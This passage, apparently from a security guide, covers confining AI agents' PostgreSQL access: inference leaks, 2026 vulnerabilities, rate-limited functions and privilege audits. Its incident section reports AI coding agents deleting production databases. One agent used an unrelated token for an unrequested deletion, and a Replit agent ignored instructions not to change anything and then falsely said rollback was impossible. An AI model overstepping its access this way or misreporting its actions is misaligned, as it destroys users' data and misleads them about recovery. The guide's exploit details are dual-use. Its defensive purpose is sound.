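Programmers should use a tested library instead of writing the noise themselves. PostgreSQL's random() function, for example, produces a predictable series if the session sets its starting value. An agent with raw SQL access could set that value, call the function to learn the noise and subtract it. *DPSQL+* (Matsumoto, Takakura and colleagues, 2026) describes a library that accepts only a safe subset of SQL, tracks the cumulative privacy loss and works with several database engines. It also enforces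 a minimum group size, because some organisations' rules require one and noise alone doesn't guarantee it. In tests on standard analytical queries, it allowed substantially more questions within the same privacy budget than earlier libraries did. A per-procedure grant works well with such a library because it can stop the agent from bypassing the noise by reading the table directly.

### Constraints that reveal hidden rows

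The database can also reveal information without returning any data. PostgreSQL must check every row to prevent duplicate keys and references to missing rows. These integrity checks therefore always bypass row-level security, according to PostgreSQL's *Row Security Policies*.

Suppose the shop requires each customer's email address to be unique, and a new function lets the agent register customers. If the agent tries to register an address that already exists, the function fails with a duplicate-key error. The agent then knows that the owner of that address is a customer, although it can't read the customers table.

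When Bartunov raised this problem on the PostgreSQL developers' mailing list, *Re: row level security* (2013) replied that such leaks are unavoidable in principle but minor, because the attacker has to guess the value. They are minor for long random codes, but an email address is easy to guess, and an attacker often has a particular person in mind. An agent can also try thousands of addresses.

Foreign keys, which require a value in one table to exist in another, have the same effect. The function get_own_order_status returns nothing both for another customer's order and for an order that doesn't exist, so it doesn't reveal which order numbers other customers have. A programmer could undo this protection by adding a function that files a complaint about an order number. If only a foreign key checks the number, the complaint succeeds for any existing order and fails for any other number.

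PostgreSQL's *CREATE POLICY* (2026) suggests writing policies so that users can't make changes that would reveal a hidden value, or using generated keys with no outside meaning. The shop can't generate its customers' email addresses, but its function can give the same reply in both cases and send any further information to the address itself. The complaint function should first check that the order belongs to the customer, and treat other people's orders the same as missing ones.

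### Errors and timing

Error messages can also contain data. PostgreSQL's *Rules and Privileges* describes a view that hides all telephone numbers beginning with 412. When a user who may read the view adds a condition to their query, PostgreSQL may test that condition before the view's to save time, and so apply it to the hidden rows. If the condition tries to convert each telephone number into another type, the conversion fails and the error message includes the number.

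The view's owner can prevent this with the security_barrier option from the AlloyDB example, which makes PostgreSQL apply the view's filter first. Row-level security does the same by default. The only functions that can still run before the filter are those marked as leakproof, which reveal nothing about their arguments except through their results. The protection makes some queries much slower because PostgreSQL can't always use an index. The shop's functions don't need this protection, since PostgreSQL runs a definer's-rights function separately and applies the caller's conditions only to what it returns.

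Neither safeguard hides how long a query takes. According to PostgreSQL's manual, attackers may learn something about the amount of data they can't see, or its most common values, from run times or from the query plan, the database's description of how it will execute a query. Cases where the planner's statistics expose actual values are bugs, which updates fix. If such leaks are a concern, the manual says it is "probably unwise to grant any access to the data at all". That would be excessive for most organizations, but very sensitive rows belong in a separate database. An agent with raw SQL access can time a statement thousands of times inside the database, but if the agent is limited to fixed calls, the connector can leave run times out of its replies.

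A policy that looks up the user's rights in another table has a different timing problem. Suppose an administrator withdraws Mallory's access to a row and writes a secret into it in the same transaction. If Mallory's session is already waiting to lock that row, it gets the secret once the transaction commits, because PostgreSQL checks the policy against the old access rights. One of the simplest fixes in PostgreSQL's documentation is to withdraw the access first and write the secret only after all transactions that were running at that point have ended.

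### When there is nothing to infer

Subtraction and trackers are no threat when a procedure uses only rows that the person asking may already read. If customers could ask for the total of their own orders over any period, comparing two answers would reveal only facts about their own purchases. Similarly, if an employee's job includes reading the whole orders table, a minimum group size in spending_summary restricts that employee's queries without protecting anything.

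The condition applies to everyone who sees the answers. If the employee forwards the agent's two Elmford totals to a supplier, the supplier can do the subtraction too.

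## PostgreSQL's 2026 security fixes and what a restricted role could reach

Every refusal in the shop example depends on PostgreSQL's code, which has bugs. In 2026 its developers fixed 96 security vulnerabilities, according to the list on PostgreSQL's website. More than half have a severity score of 8.8 out of 10, mostly because they let attackers run their own code, usually on the database server. An attacker who can run code there can read the files in which PostgreSQL stores its tables, including the payment tokens, because grants don't restrict access to those files.

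| Release date | Version 18 release | Vulnerabilities fixed | Of these, scored 8.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 February 2026 | 18.2 | 5 | 3 |
| 26 February 2026 | 18.3 | 0 | 0 |
| 14 May 2026 | 18.4 | 11 | 4 |
| 13 August 2026 | 18.6 | 28 | 14 |
| 12 November 2026 | 18.7 | 52 | 32 |

The August 2025 update, by contrast, fixed three vulnerabilities (PostgreSQL, 2025), and the November 2025 update fixed two.

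PostgreSQL 18.5 was never released. According to PostgreSQL's *Release Notes* (2026), the developers found a regression (a new fault in something that had worked before) after packaging it, so the August fixes for version 18 first reached users in 18.6. Several vulnerability records still list 18.5 as the fixed version.

The lists deliberately leave out cases where a logged-in user overloads the server with a valid SQL statement, because PostgreSQL's security team does not usually count these as vulnerabilities. Updating PostgreSQL will therefore not stop shop_agent from writing a query that never finishes if it has raw SQL access.

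### What an attacker needs

The table groups the 80 flaws from August and November by what an attacker needs. PostgreSQL does not classify them this way, so the grouping is an inference from short descriptions, and a few flaws may belong in a different row. The last column assumes that shop_agent has raw SQL access in the database set up earlier.

| What the attacker needs | August | November | Could shop_agent use it? |
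|---|---|---|---|
| A login that can send SQL | 7 | 6 | Yes |
| Possibly just a login; the descriptions leave it open | 0 | 4 | Perhaps |
| The right to create or alter objects | 5 | 16 | No |
| Certain rights on a table, view or role, or an unusual setup | 1 | 8 | Not as the shop is set up |
| The right to replicate data, or control of a server that data comes from | 1 | 1 | No |
| An optional extension or programming language | 8 | 10 | Only if it is installed and still open to the role |
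| A victim who runs a faulty client program, such as the backup tool | 4 | 6 | No, with one exception |
| A network connection to the server, at or before login | 2 | 1 | The grants make no difference |

By default, PUBLIC may create temporary tables, so in an ordinary database any login can reach most of the 21 flaws that require the right to create objects. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-16238* (2026) describes one such flaw in a function that imports table statistics, where the right to create temporary objects is enough. Because the shop revoked TEMPORARY, the agent cannot reach these flaws either.

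The best known of them, CVE-2026-6460, shows why creating database objects is so useful to an attacker. It concerns composite types, which contain several fields. PostgreSQL creates one for the rows of every table. Values in the server's memory aren't labelled by type, so PostgreSQL interprets them using the type's current definition. If someone changes a field from a number to text while an old value is still in use, PostgreSQL may treat the old number as the memory address of some text. An attacker who chose that number then controls which memory address the server reads.

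Security researcher Mehmet Ince traced the fault to a feature added in May 2004 and used it to run commands on the server, according to IlSoftware.it's *PostgreSQL, falla nascosta da 22 anni permette di eseguire codice*. Ince withheld the last step from his public account. Nobody had reported a real attack when Network Security Magazine's *PostgreSQL Patches 52 Flaws, Including 22-Year-Old Bug Enabling Authenticated RCE* appeared. The shop_agent role cannot define a type or alter a table, so it cannot set up the mismatch.

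The shop's grants block only one of the three ways to reach an extension. If an extension such as fuzzystrmatch, which compares similar-sounding words, has its functions in the public schema, the shop's REVOKE on that schema already keeps the agent from calling them.

Seven of the 18 flaws in the extensions row are in PL/Perl, which lets programmers write database functions in Perl. As with PL/pgSQL, any login can normally run PL/Perl code through the DO command until an administrator revokes PUBLIC's USAGE privilege on the language or, if nothing depends on the language, removes it.

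Revoking privileges does not protect against a flaw in pg_stat_statements, an extension that many administrators install to find slow queries. The extension records the text of every query with the constants removed, and in version 18 it misjudged how much memory the shortened text would need. PostgreSQL's *CVE-2026-14676* (2026) describes the attacker only as the query's author, who could run code on the server by including specially made array constants. An agent would not have to call the extension, which processes every query the agent sends. Until the update, the only protection was to switch the extension off or let only trusted users write queries.

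These measures leave 13 flaws, and possibly as many as 17, that shop_agent could have used through raw SQL. Nine of the 13 could lead to code execution. They are in ordinary parts of the system: text search, regular expressions, date formatting, cursors (which fetch a result a few rows at a time) and the handling of very large values. An attacker who knew of one before the update would have needed only that one, so the narrow role made a successful attack less likely but did not rule it out.

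Fixed calls would have blocked nearly all 13, because the agent could not have chosen the functions or sent the oversized values that the attacks need. PostgreSQL's *CVE-2026-14662* (2026), on a fault in two text-search types, describes attacks on the database by an application's users through the application as unlikely, because values of these types usually come from the application's own logic. An agent with raw SQL access writes that logic itself.

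### Code execution through "internal" arguments

CVE-2026-14680 is the clearest example of a flaw that no grant in the shop's setup would have stopped. PostgreSQL is written in C, and its functions often pass each other working data, such as the running state of a calculation over many rows. A function that takes such data declares an argument of type "internal". This one type covers many unrelated kinds of data, and PostgreSQL relies on its own code to always supply the right kind.

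SQL was never supposed to call these functions directly. PostgreSQL's *CVE-2026-14680* (2026) explains that the safeguards against such calls had gaps. An attacker could use a gap to pass a function the wrong type of data. The function would then treat some of the bytes as memory addresses, as in Ince's attack, and the attacker could run code as the operating system account that runs the database.

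Any user could do this without a table, temporary objects or an extension, and Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-14680* (2026) lists no special configuration as a requirement. PostgreSQL now rejects every call from SQL to a function that takes or returns "internal".

An agent limited to fixed calls to the shop's three functions could not reach the flaw. It can choose an order number, a ticket number and some text, and none of these makes PostgreSQL call a different function.

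A second August flaw also required only the ability to send SQL. It involved the commands that run a prepared statement or fetch rows from a cursor. PostgreSQL uses two internal objects for each of these, one for the command and one for the query behind it, and an attacker could cause their column types to differ. According to PostgreSQL's *CVE-2026-16239* (2026), this flaw also allowed code execution.

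### Cast functions that ran without the EXECUTE privilege

One November flaw was in the EXECUTE check itself, which the whole scheme depends on, but it matters much less to the shop.

PostgreSQL calls a cast function automatically when a query needs a value converted to another type, and it is supposed to check first that the role has EXECUTE on the function. Releasebot's *Postgresql Updates & Release Notes* (2026), which reproduces the notes for version 18.7, lists two places where this check was missing. PostgreSQL did not check when converting values to JSON, a text format for exchanging data, or when enforcing foreign keys, which can require converting a value before comparing it with the one it refers to.

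Suppose the shop had a type for card references, with a cast to JSON that looks up the card and returns its last four digits. The function behind the cast has definer's rights, and only the billing software's role has EXECUTE on it. Another role that could produce a value of this type could pass it to the built-in function to_json, and PostgreSQL would run the cast function even though that role lacks EXECUTE on it.

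An attacker can exploit the flaw only if someone has registered a function as a cast and then revoked PUBLIC's permission to execute it. This is rare, since such functions would typically be open to everyone, according to the release notes. The refund function from the earlier example is not a cast, so the flaw did not open it, and shop_agent could not have registered it as one. Even if the card type existed, the agent could not name it without USAGE on the shop schema.

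With fixed calls, the conversion could happen only where a programmer had written it into one of the shop's functions. The agent could at most influence the value being converted.

### Row rules that outlived a role change

Row-level security had a flaw that fixed calls do not help with. PostgreSQL often saves a query's plan for reuse, and the plan includes the row rules that applied to the role at the time. If an administrator then changes the role's memberships, PostgreSQL should discard the plan, but before the August update it did not always do so.

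Suppose the shop lets members of the support_leads group read all tickets, while other staff see only their own team's. Maria's agent connects under her login, which belongs to the group.

1. The connector runs its query for open tickets. PostgreSQL plans it with the rule for support_leads and keeps the plan.
2. Maria changes jobs, and an administrator removes the login from the group.
3. The connector runs the query again over the same connection. PostgreSQL reuses the plan and returns every ticket.

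According to PostgreSQL's *CVE-2026-14666*, the old rule stays in force until another event clears the plan or the session ends. The old rule can let a user change rows as well as read them. The severity score is only 4.2 because an attacker must tailor the attack to how a particular application revokes rights.

An agent with raw SQL could prepare a query in advance and hold the session open in case its rights were later reduced. The problem could also arise without an attacker, because many connectors prepare their queries automatically and keep connections open for hours. Even a connector that makes only fixed calls could return the wrong rows to an honest employee. Closing a role's connections after reducing its rights would have prevented this, even on an unpatched server.

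The customer rule in the earlier example was not affected, because it looks up the login in a table each time the query runs. PostgreSQL failed to detect changes to roles, not changes to table contents. Moving customer 7's login to another customer would have taken effect at once.

The November update fixed more gaps in row-level security. One let a role remove itself from restrictive policies, which narrow what other policies allow, by running a clean-up command meant for roles that an administrator is about to delete. An employee's assistant with raw SQL and its own login could have done this if a restrictive policy named that login. The shop's role could not have, because its policies apply to shop_api. Allowing only fixed calls would have blocked the command in either case.

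### Hidden values in the planner's statistics

PostgreSQL's developers have had to fix leaks through the planner's statistics more persistently than any other class of bug. Before a query runs, the planner estimates how many rows each condition will match, using a stored sample of each column's contents. The sample includes the most common values and a series of values that divide the column into equal parts. To make its estimate, the planner may run the condition's operator on these sampled values.

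The sample contains real data. If an attacker supplies an operator whose function prints or stores its inputs, the planner passes that function values from rows the query would never return. The run-time filters don't prevent this, because the leak happens before the query starts.

| Year of fix | Identifier | What the planner's sample could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | CVE-2017-7484 | Values from columns that the user had no permission to read |
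| 2019 | CVE-2019-10130 | Values from rows that row-level security hid from the user |
| 2025 | CVE-2025-8713 | Values behind views the user could not access, and hidden rows in tables divided into parts |

Each fix added a check to the planner. After 2017, the planner checked that the user could read a column before applying an operator that might leak its data. This did not protect tables whose row rules let the user read the column in only some rows. A 2019 fix extended the protection to those tables, according to the announcement preserved in FreeBSD's *The PostgreSQL Global Development Group has released an update to all*. PostgreSQL's *Release Notes* (2025) describe the latest change as tightening the same checks.

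Again, shop_agent is protected mainly because it cannot create objects. It cannot define its own operator, so it has to use the built-in ones, few of which reveal the values they compare. An agent with fixed calls can't choose an operator at all. The risk was greater for the employee's assistant, which may write any query on the orders table but sees only some rows. If PUBLIC still had TEMPORARY, or if the assistant could create objects in any schema, it could have supplied its own operator and read sampled values from other people's orders.

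A related flaw, with a score of 4.3, came up in November. PostgreSQL sometimes failed to detect that an expression could leak its input, so it ran the expression before the filter in a view with the security_barrier option. It is reasonable to expect more flaws of this kind, because the planner is complicated and all its optimisations must follow the same rules.

### Where fixed calls still let an attack through

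An attacker can exploit some flaws by supplying only a value, which a fixed call can deliver. PostgreSQL's *CVE-2026-14669* (2026) describes a flaw in to_char, the function that formats dates, through which whoever chose the time zone could overwrite memory with an overlong zone abbreviation. An agent with raw SQL can set its own session's time zone, while an agent limited to fixed calls normally cannot. But if the shop showed delivery times in each customer's local time and let the model fill in the zone as free text, the connector would pass an overlong abbreviation from the model to the server. A connector that accepts only names from a list of known zones avoids this.

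Search terms may be another example. In February the developers fixed a fault in pg_trgm, an extension that speeds up searches for parts of words. In version 18 the fault could cause writes past the end of a buffer in the server's memory, and its severity rating is based on an attacker with no privileges. If the shop's ticket search used a pg_trgm index, a customer's search term may have been able to reach the faulty code even though the function and connector were written correctly.

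Stored text can do damage much later, which is the exception in the table's row on client programs. A backup in plain SQL contains a command to load each table, followed by the table's rows. An administrator restores it with psql, PostgreSQL's command-line program. If the load command failed at the start, for instance because the table did not exist, psql used to read the rows as commands. Those rows include the replies that an agent writes with add_ticket_reply. An attacker could have had the agent store a reply containing SQL, which would run with the administrator's rights if someone restored the backup and the command to load the replies failed.

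The attack requires a good deal of luck, and PostgreSQL rates it as complex. Even so, the agent does only what its grants allow, and the harm happens in a session that those grants do not cover. The August update makes psql skip the rows, but it has to be installed on the machine where the administrator runs psql, which is often not the database server.

Flaws at or before login don't depend on the grants or the connector. One in version 18 let an attacker crash the server without logging in, by sending a well-timed request to cancel a query. A firewall that admits only the connector and the shop's other servers blocks attempts from other machines.

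### Who found the flaws

The credits partly explain why the numbers rose so fast. For 30 of the 52 November flaws, the release notes reproduced by Releasebot credit Anthropic's programme for open-source software, the security firm Ada Logics together with Anthropic's model Claude, or OpenAI's security teams. Many of these credits also name people who reported the same flaw. Anthropic's programme also wrote or helped to write several of the fixes.

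In August such teams had a part in 6 of the 28. Amy Burnett of OpenAI Codex Security reported the flaw involving "internal" arguments. Ben Morris, working with Claude and Anthropic's researchers, found the cursor flaw, which the PostgreSQL developer Peter Geoghegan also reported. The May notes credit the firm Calif.io, again with Claude, for a way to crash a connection during login. Others listed may have used AI without the notes mentioning it.

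People without a credited AI partner still found a good share of the flaws. Geoghegan alone reported four of the November flaws that score 8.8, and Noah Misch, another PostgreSQL developer, found one of the two gaps in the EXECUTE check.

More searching explains the rise better than worse code does, since one of the faults had been there for 22 years. The counts also do not show that PostgreSQL is less safe than MySQL, Oracle, SQL Server or Neo4j, because a count depends on how many people are looking for flaws, whether they can read the source code, and how a project divides its fixes into entries. PostgreSQL assigns its own vulnerability numbers and publishes every entry on one page. An engine with a shorter list may have fewer flaws or may have had less attention.

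Attackers can use the same kinds of model to search the same source code. Each release also helps them, because the published fix shows where the fault was.

### Updating as part of containment

An administrator who gives an agent raw SQL access relies more heavily on the database engine than one who runs an ordinary application, and should install updates sooner. If several servers need updating, those with such agents should come first. A minor update is usually quick. According to PostgreSQL (2026), the administrator only has to stop the server and replace its program files, without exporting and reloading the data.

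The November update takes more work than most. Full protection against Ince's attack requires rebuilding the extensions written in C, and a few of those need changes to their source code. A new setting, composite_type_mismatch, can turn the checks off for extensions that are not ready, but this brings back the risk. Some indexes may also need rebuilding. Version 14 received its last fixes on the same day, so servers that still run it will remain exposed to any vulnerabilities found later. Version 19, which came out a week later, includes all earlier fixes.

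When an update has to wait, an administrator can sometimes block access to the faulty code. Lutra Security lists revoking PUBLIC's EXECUTE privilege as a workaround for the flaw in the statistics import. The same should work for ts_rank_cd, a built-in function for ranking search results that had a memory fault until November, if nothing in the shop uses it. This workaround doesn't help when the fault is in something every query needs.

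Until someone reports a flaw, no update can protect against it, and the shop depends on limits on what the agent can do. Allowing only fixed calls limits the agent the most. Where the data is stored also matters, because code that runs as the database's operating system account can read every database on that server, regardless of role permissions. If the shop kept its payment tokens on a separate server, and the support database didn't hold a login for it, an attacker who took over the support database would still have to break into the second server.

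## Production databases deleted by AI coding agents

An AI agent can destroy production (live) data without an attacker or a fault in the database engine. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for running car rental businesses. The agent deleted it through the hosting provider and sent no destructive statements to the database.

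### One request to the hosting provider

The agent was Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and the provider was Railway. PocketOS's founder, Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, gives this sequence:

1. During a routine task in the staging environment, which PocketOS used for testing, the agent ran into credentials that did not match.
2. It set out to fix this by deleting a Railway volume, the virtual disk on which a service keeps its files. Nobody had asked for a deletion.
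3. It looked for an API token, which is a password for software, and found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains.
4. It sent Railway one request, volumeDelete, with the identifier of a volume. Railway deleted the volume at once, and the production database with it.

The agent later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. Futurism warns that Crane's account relies heavily on this explanation, and a model's explanation of its actions is not a record of why it took them. But Railway confirmed the token and the request.

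The next morning, the rental companies had no record of the people who arrived to collect cars. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and helped customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. By 27 April Railway had recovered the data, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026).

Crane had written that Railway kept the backups in the volume, so they were lost with it. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's Abdelwahab explains that the deletion spread to the backups and made them look unavailable in the dashboard. He adds that Railway also keeps disaster copies at another site. The recovery supports Railway's version, but customers shouldn't count on one. Railway's *Backups* page still warns that wiping a volume deletes all its backups, so a company needs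 another copy elsewhere, under a login the agent can't access.

The two sides also disagree about tokens. Crane called every Railway token "effectively root". Abdelwahab points out that narrower ones existed and that PocketOS's token covered the whole account, though he concedes that the site did not make the choice obvious. According to Railway's *Public API* page, ordinary tokens cover an account, a workspace or one environment of a project, but none is limited to certain operations. A token limited to staging would have saved the database, but a production token issued for changing domains could presumably still have deleted the production volume.

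Since August 2025, Railway had let customers undo volume deletions within 48 hours (Railway, 2025), but only deletions made in the dashboard. Eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, a customer who did not mention any AI reported using the volumeDelete API call to remove one of two conflicting PostgreSQL volumes and picking the wrong one (antjanlaban, *Postgress volume lost*, 2026). A Railway employee replied that the deletion was permanent. After the PocketOS deletion, Railway extended the 48-hour delay to deletions made through the API (Railway, *Changelog #0288*, 2026).

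Per-procedure grants would not have protected PocketOS's database. Railway deletes a volume without logging in to the database, so database roles and privileges do not apply. PostgreSQL stores its roles and grants on the same volume as the tables, so deleting the volume deletes the restrictions too.

### Replit: one database for building and for live data

In July 2025 an agent made by Replit, a service for building and hosting apps, used its own database access to delete a live database. The agent had spent nine days building an app for SaaStr, a community for people who run software businesses. SaaStr had told it eleven times in capital letters to change nothing, but it deleted 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 company profiles. The agent then wrongly said that a rollback was impossible, but SaaStr got the data back.

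A role without the right to delete would have prevented the deletion. But the agent was building the app, so it had to create and alter tables, which a role as narrow as shop_agent would not allow. Replit used one database for both development and live data, so the agent needed those rights on the live data too.

Replit responded by separating the development database from the live one. According to Replit, the agent can now edit the development database but can only query a read-only copy of the live one. Changes to table structure reach the live database when the user publishes the app and approves them. If someone accidentally deletes the entire live database, Replit can restore it within seven days.

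However, publishing does not copy functions, procedures or grants. If the web shop set up its restricted role in Replit's development database, the live database would lack the three functions and their permissions until someone ran the commands there too.

### A live address in the wrong field

The third deletion happened after a developer connected Claude Opus 5 to the live Supabase database of a personal project and let it repair the schema. A command that was only supposed to compare two versions of the schema caused the deletion. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026) dates the deletion to 28 July 2026.

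The agent used Prisma, a tool that manages database structure through migrations, files of changes to apply in order. Older versions of Prisma work out the expected structure by replaying these files in a disposable "shadow" database. *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (Madden, 2026), written for Prisma's maker, explains that the tool empties the shadow database at the start of every run without asking for confirmation. The agent had entered the live database's address as the shadow address.

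Antipov (2026) reports in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* that all 22 tables lost their contents. Two of them disappeared altogether because the outdated migration files did not include them. The developer recovered most of the content from backups and other sources.

An employee asked to approve a command called `prisma migrate diff` might well have agreed, and a filter searching the command for DROP would have found nothing. A narrow role would have stopped the deletion, because PostgreSQL checks the statements Prisma sends, whatever the command is called. A database address normally includes the role's name and password, so the role's restrictions apply even when the address is put in the wrong field. If that field had contained shop_agent's address, Prisma would have received a permission error.

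As with Replit, the agent needed wider rights than that to do its job. It could have had an owner's login for a test copy, and a person could then have applied the finished migration to the live database.

Madden argues that warnings don't work on agents, partly because the error message often names the option that overrides the warning. Prisma 8 therefore has no shadow database and no reset command. Madden admits, though, that no tool can stop a program that holds the database credentials from opening its own connection.

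### Routes that bypass the role

A coding agent can usually read files and run commands, so it can search a disk for passwords, which a support agent limited to three fixed calls cannot do. The grants on the coding agent's database login then cover only one of several routes to the data.

| Route | What decides whether it works |
|---|---|
| SQL as shop_agent | The role's grants |
| SQL with another password that the agent finds | The other role's grants |
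| The hosting provider's interface | The scope of the token |
| The database's files on the server | The operating system's file permissions |

The provider's API can expose data as well as delete it. Railway's API can reset database passwords and manage a service's variables, where programmers usually keep database addresses. An agent with a broad enough API token might get an owner's login that way and read the payment tokens. An agent can also destroy more than a database. Claude Code erased the network, services and database of Alexey Grigorev's website after a setup mistake on a new laptop (Fortune, 2026). Grigorev restored the data with help from AWS.

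A stronger login for people doesn't protect against a token left in a file. Railway (2026) noted that API tokens stayed exempt when it let companies require two-factor authentication from all their members. The agent should therefore run under an operating system account, or in a container, that cannot read other credentials.

Abdelwahab recommends Railway's own MCP server, where the user signs in through a browser and chooses which projects the agent may manage. The server's tokens are short-lived and never stored on disk. An agent can still do a lot of damage with tools it is allowed to use, so Abdelwahab's claim that the predefined tools make it impossible for an agent to go rogue is too strong.

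### Ten thousand permitted cancellations

Suppose the shop gives its staff's agent a fourth function, cancel_order. An employee asks the agent to cancel some leftover test orders, and the agent mistakes ten thousand real orders for tests. PostgreSQL allows every call, because an EXECUTE grant doesn't limit how many times the agent can call the function. If the agent has raw SQL access, it could call the function for all of the orders in one short statement. A planted instruction could also cause the agent to do this.

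The limits have to go inside the function. This version allows twenty attempts an hour and delays each cancellation by two days:

```sql
ALTER TABLE shop.orders ADD COLUMN cancel_after timestamptz;
CREATE TABLE shop.cancel_budget (remaining int NOT NULL);
INSERT INTO shop.cancel_budget VALUES (20);
GRANT SELECT (cancel_after), UPDATE (cancel_after)
  ON shop.orders TO shop_api;
GRANT SELECT, UPDATE ON shop.cancel_budget TO shop_api;

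CREATE FUNCTION agent_api.cancel_order(order_id bigint)
RETURNS timestamptz
LANGUAGE sql SECURITY DEFINER
SET search_path = pg_catalog, pg_temp
BEGIN ATOMIC
  WITH allowed AS (
    UPDATE shop.cancel_budget SET remaining = remaining - 1
    WHERE remaining > 0 RETURNING remaining)
  UPDATE shop.orders AS o
  SET cancel_after = now() + interval '48 hours'
  WHERE o.order_id = cancel_order.order_id
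    AND o.status = 'paid' AND o.cancel_after IS NULL
    AND EXISTS (SELECT 1 FROM allowed)
  RETURNING o.cancel_after;
END;
```

The administrator creates it as shop_api and grants it to shop_agent, like the other functions. A scheduled job under another role resets the budget to 20 every hour, and a second job carries out the cancellations that are due. The warehouse holds any order with a date in cancel_after.

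With the rate limit, ten thousand cancellations would take 500 hours, or nearly three weeks. Every call updates the same budget row, so PostgreSQL processes simultaneous calls one at a time, and two calls can't both use the last cancellation in the budget. An agent with raw SQL access can't get around the limit by rolling back a transaction, because that undoes the cancellation as well as restoring the budget. But it could block everyone else's cancellations by leaving a transaction open.

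The limit also slows legitimate work. If a supplier went bankrupt, cancelling 300 orders through the agent would take staff 15 hours. An agent that keeps making mistakes can use up the limit for all its users, since even calls with a wrong order number count. Separate limits for each employee would prevent that, but the connector would have to supply the employee's identity.

A rate limit works only when each call can do little harm. Railway allows Pro plan customers 10,000 API requests an hour, and a single request deleted PocketOS's database.

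The function's row cap lets each call change at most one order. If the shop also wanted a function that cancels all orders before a certain date, that function should count the matching orders first and reject the whole request if there are more than a fixed number. Stopping silently at the cap might lead the agent to call again. Rejecting large requests means staff have to split them or do them without the agent. A row cap also needs a rate limit, because it does not restrict the number of calls.

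Prisma 8 has a related check that runs outside the database. Programmers can make it reject any DELETE that has no WHERE clause, because such a DELETE would remove every row of a table. The check doesn't stop a DELETE whose WHERE clause matches every row, or SQL that reaches the database without going through Prisma.

**Reversible changes.** With the two-day delay, at most 960 cancellations would be waiting when the first one became final. Until then, staff could undo them all by clearing the dates. This works only if every consequence is delayed too, including the refund and the customer email. Real cancellations also take two days longer, and the shop can't sell the reserved goods during that time.

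A delay can also look like a failure. Railway kept deleted volumes on the list during the 48-hour delay, so meirelon kept repeating the deletions and reported in *Detached volumes can't be deleted* that they had no effect. An agent could easily do the same, so cancel_order returns the time when the cancellation becomes final.

Somebody also has to notice the mistake in time. According to a Railway reply in *Attach and detach on a soft-deleted volume didn't work as expected*, a deleted volume is frozen during the 48 hours, and administrators restore it through an emailed link. If nobody reads that email over a long weekend, the chance to undo the deletion is lost. The shop should alert staff when the hourly budget runs out.

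Larger batches could require a supervisor's approval. The agent would call a function that only stores a list of orders, and a supervisor would approve the list through another function, on which shop_agent has no EXECUTE privilege. Crane wants destructive operations to require a confirmation that an agent cannot complete, and suggests typing the volume's name, or approval by text message or email. Typing the name is a weak test because an agent can look it up. The supervisor's approval is stronger, but only if the agent cannot read a file containing the supervisor's password.

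The approval should apply to the exact orders on the list, not to a condition such as "all unpaid orders", which may match many more by the time the supervisor responds. Similarly, Prisma's override in version 8 allows only the operations listed in the current plan, whereas its old one allowed any data loss that followed. The supervisor should also see the number of orders and their total value, because it is hard to judge from a function's name how much damage it can do.

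Approval takes staff time, and orders may ship while a request waits. The shop should ask for approval only when a batch exceeds the hourly budget, so that supervisors don't tire of requests.

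## Testing that the restricted role is really restricted

A command meant to restrict a role can succeed without having the intended effect. For example, PostgreSQL accepts a default-privileges command with IN SCHEMA that changes nothing, and it gives no warning if a colleague later grants something to PUBLIC. The administrator therefore has to check what shop_agent can do, whether the database refuses everything else, and whether the permitted functions do only what they should. The checks below use the role as the shop first built it, with get_order_status, list_open_tickets and add_ticket_reply.

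### Computing the role's privileges

PostgreSQL can calculate whether a role has a given privilege, using what PostgreSQL's *System Information Functions and Operators* calls access privilege inquiry functions. These add up the role's own grants, PUBLIC's, and those of any group whose privileges the role inherits. They leave out groups that the role can only switch to, so the audit starts with memberships. A superuser connected to shopdb runs this query:

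```sql
SELECT rolname, rolsuper, rolcreaterole, rolcreatedb,
       rolreplication, rolbypassrls
FROM pg_roles
WHERE pg_has_role('shop_agent', oid, 'MEMBER');
```

The result should be a single row, for shop_agent itself, with "false" in the other five columns. The query tests MEMBER because an audit that tested USAGE could miss a staff group that the agent can switch to. USAGE covers only roles whose privileges are available without SET ROLE, according to Yellowbrick's *PG_HAS_ROLE*, which documents the same function in a related database.

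The second query finds everything the role owns and every object with a grant in its name, in all databases on the server:

```sql
SELECT d.datname, s.classid::regclass AS kind, s.objid, s.deptype
FROM pg_shdepend AS s LEFT JOIN pg_database AS d ON d.oid = s.dbid
WHERE s.refclassid = 'pg_authid'::regclass
  AND s.refobjid = 'shop_agent'::regrole;
```

For shop_agent it returns four rows, one for the schema agent_api and three for the functions. All four have type "a", which marks an entry in an access list. Type "o" would mean that the role owns something.

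Neither query covers privileges that come through PUBLIC. The next two do, and both should return nothing:

```sql
-- Functions the role can execute, apart from built-ins and the three
SELECT p.oid::regprocedure, p.prosecdef, p.proowner::regrole
FROM pg_proc AS p
WHERE p.oid >= 16384
  AND has_function_privilege('shop_agent', p.oid, 'EXECUTE')
  AND p.oid NOT IN (
    'agent_api.get_order_status(bigint)'::regprocedure,
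    'agent_api.list_open_tickets()'::regprocedure,
    'agent_api.add_ticket_reply(bigint,text)'::regprocedure);

-- Tables and views on which the role has any right
SELECT c.oid::regclass
FROM pg_class AS c
WHERE c.oid >= 16384 AND c.relkind IN ('r', 'p', 'v', 'm', 'f')
  AND (has_table_privilege('shop_agent', c.oid,
                           'DELETE, TRUNCATE, TRIGGER')
    OR has_any_column_privilege('shop_agent', c.oid,
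                           'SELECT, INSERT, UPDATE, REFERENCES'));
```

PostgreSQL gives objects created after the server's initial setup an internal number of 16384 or higher. Filtering by that number is safer than excluding the `pg_catalog` schema, because a superuser or an extension can add functions to that schema. Tacnode's *System Information Functions and Operators* explains that a privilege check listing several privileges returns true if the role has any one of them. This is useful when searching for excess rights, but would be misleading when testing whether a role has every right it needs.

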